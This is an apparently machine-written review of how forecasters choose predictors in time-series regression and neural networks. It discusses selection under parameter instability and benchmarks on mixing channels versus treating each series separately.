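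Feedback can distort the ranking, much as it weakens Haugh's test. In the 0.8 system, $x_{t-1}$ explains only 14 percent of the residual variance but removes 39 percent in a full regression, so a less useful predictor could rank above it.

Gelper and Croux simulated 150 observations with 20 candidate predictors, of which five were relevant at two lags each. Their method selected exactly those five in 26 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for forward selection on residuals and 1 percent for least-angle regression without lags. Forward selection chose only relevant predictors but missed some of them in 61 percent of runs, compared with 42 percent for their method. Forward selection's one-step squared error was 6 percent larger than their method's. All the methods had errors of 55 or more, far above the noise variance of 2, which is surprising for models that usually contained the strongest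 predictors. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of their errors.

They also forecast American industrial production from 131 other monthly series and tested the forecasts on the second half of 1960 to 2003. One month ahead, the method's squared error was 7 percent lower than forward selection's and 12 percent lower than a factor model's, but neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level. Six months ahead, its 9 percent advantage over forward selection was significant. The chosen models contained only two to four predictors. For Belgian industrial production, forecast from 75 candidate European sentiment surveys, the method was significantly better than its three competitors at one and three months ahead but had the largest error at two months. The tables include neither the LASSO nor an autoregressive benchmark.

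### When the coefficients change

These methods assume stable relationships. Forecasters who doubt this often give recent observations more weight, but it is not obvious whether they should do so when selecting predictors, estimating coefficients, or both. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, recommend unweighted data for selection and weighted data only for estimation.

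Forecasting requires the current value of a coefficient, whereas selecting a predictor only requires evidence that it mattered on average over the sample. Giving older observations less weight discards some of that evidence. Weighting each observation by $0.95^j$, where $j$ is its age, leaves a regression with effectively about 20 observations, however long the sample is.

Their selection method tests the candidates one at a time, together with any variables the forecaster has already decided to include. It keeps a predictor if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of candidates, about 3.0 for 20 candidates and 3.5 for 100. The rising threshold limits false positives from searching over many predictors, but it doesn't prevent redundancy. Chudik and his coauthors call predictors "pseudo-signals" if they have no effect of their own and pass the test because they correlate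 with one that does. Their theory allows for pseudo-signals, as long as their number grows slowly, and shows that the method finds every true predictor and no pure noise as the sample grows. The theory also assumes that no predictor is "hidden" by an exact offset, as the outdoor temperature was.

The simulations had 100 candidate variables, four of which were true predictors, and coefficients that changed over time. With 100 observations, the method selected three variables on average and found 61 percent of the true predictors, while the LASSO selected between 14 and 15 and found 72 percent. With 500 observations, the method selected about six variables and found 99 percent, while the LASSO selected about 20 and found 96 percent. Weighting the data at the selection stage always made the method's forecasts worse.

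The same held for monthly returns on 28 stocks in the Dow Jones index, with 40 candidate predictors and 8,659 forecasts. Without weighting, the method predicted the direction of the return correctly 56.1 percent of the time, against at most 55.3 percent for the LASSO, and its squared errors were significantly smaller. But it selected only 0.07 predictors on average, so in most months it forecast the average return. Its advantage came mostly from leaving predictors out, which fits Welch and Goyal's results.

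For output growth in 33 countries, the method was about as accurate as the LASSO one year ahead and significantly more accurate two years ahead. Neither significantly beat a simple model that used only each country's latest growth rate and gave slightly more weight to recent data.

### Neural forecasters: mixing series or treating each alone

Designers of neural forecasters similarly choose between using the past of all the series to forecast each one and applying the same network to each series separately. The second approach is more restrictive than fitting separate dynamic regressions, because each forecast uses only the past of its own series. However, it estimates one set of parameters from the data of all the series.

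Abdelmalak, Putzke and colleagues (2026), in *MixBench-TS*, compared TSMixer, a network with layers that combine the series, with a copy trained without those layers. The mixing layers raised the squared error on all ten of the most widely used datasets, which include electricity demand, road traffic and weather, by a median of 4.9 percent. On six simulated chaotic systems, whose equations link the variables, they lowered the error by a median of 4.6 percent.

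The benchmark consists of ten other real datasets, where the median gain from mixing was 1.7 percent. Abdelmalak and colleagues chose these datasets because mixing had lowered TSMixer's test error on them, so all the gains are positive, and the three below 1 percent could easily be due to chance. The largest gain, 11.1 percent, was on measurements from the Danube in Bavaria, where changes upstream presumably reach other stations later. The researchers also tuned six models on every dataset, three that mix series and three that don't. A model that treated each series alone had the lowest squared error on all ten standard datasets but on only three of the new ones.

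They explain the difference by the timing of the dependence. Two series that move together in the same period help little in forecasting each other, because the future values of both are unknown. In the standard datasets, a median of 23 percent of the pairs of series had a stronger dependence at some lag than in the same period, compared with 55.5 percent in the new datasets and 78 percent in the chaotic systems. This measure does not account for the target's own past, so it also counts lagged dependence that adds nothing to a forecast. In the electricity data, 61 percent of the pairs had a stronger lagged dependence, but mixing still raised the error by 5.1 percent.

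Whether mixing the series helps also depends on the architecture. For air quality in Beijing's Shunyi district, one of the new datasets, mixing improved TSMixer by 1.1 percent. In an ablation on the same data in *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026), a network of a different design had a lower squared error 96 steps ahead when it treated the series separately (0.607) than when it processed them jointly (0.667), although joint processing was better 720 steps ahead.

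A network can also depend heavily on other series without forecasting better because of them. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) replaced the histories of all the other series with histories from a different date. This raised the squared error of iTransformer, a network that mixes series, by an average of 15.8 percent. This increase does not show that a network trained without the other series would have been worse, because a network that has learned from series that move together will forecast badly when they no longer do, as a regression on collinear predictors does.

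They also found that the choice of predictors did not carry over between models. With ridge regression, choosing a different set of series for each forecast horizon lowered the error in 21 of 32 cases, by 5.2 percent on average. The same choices improved iTransformer in 11 of 20 cases, by 0.2 percent on average. Using the other series more cautiously worked better. When they started from a network that treated each series alone and added a limited correction based on the others, the forecasts improved in 12 of 16 cases.

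Pretrained forecasters learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further fitting. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, using a target that exactly copied another series 8 or 16 steps later. Chronos-2 forecast much better when given the other series, but the remaining four models hardly improved. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same history predicted the target almost perfectly.

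In another experiment, the target depended on a hidden persistent series, and the models received noisy readings of it. Adding exact copies of one reading, which contain no new information, steadily raised the average error of Chronos-2 but hardly changed that of TimesFM-3. With many irrelevant series, however, the sparse regression's error rose more than that of any pretrained model. A regression that matched the data-generating process, with its parameters estimated from the same history, was almost as accurate with irrelevant series as without them.
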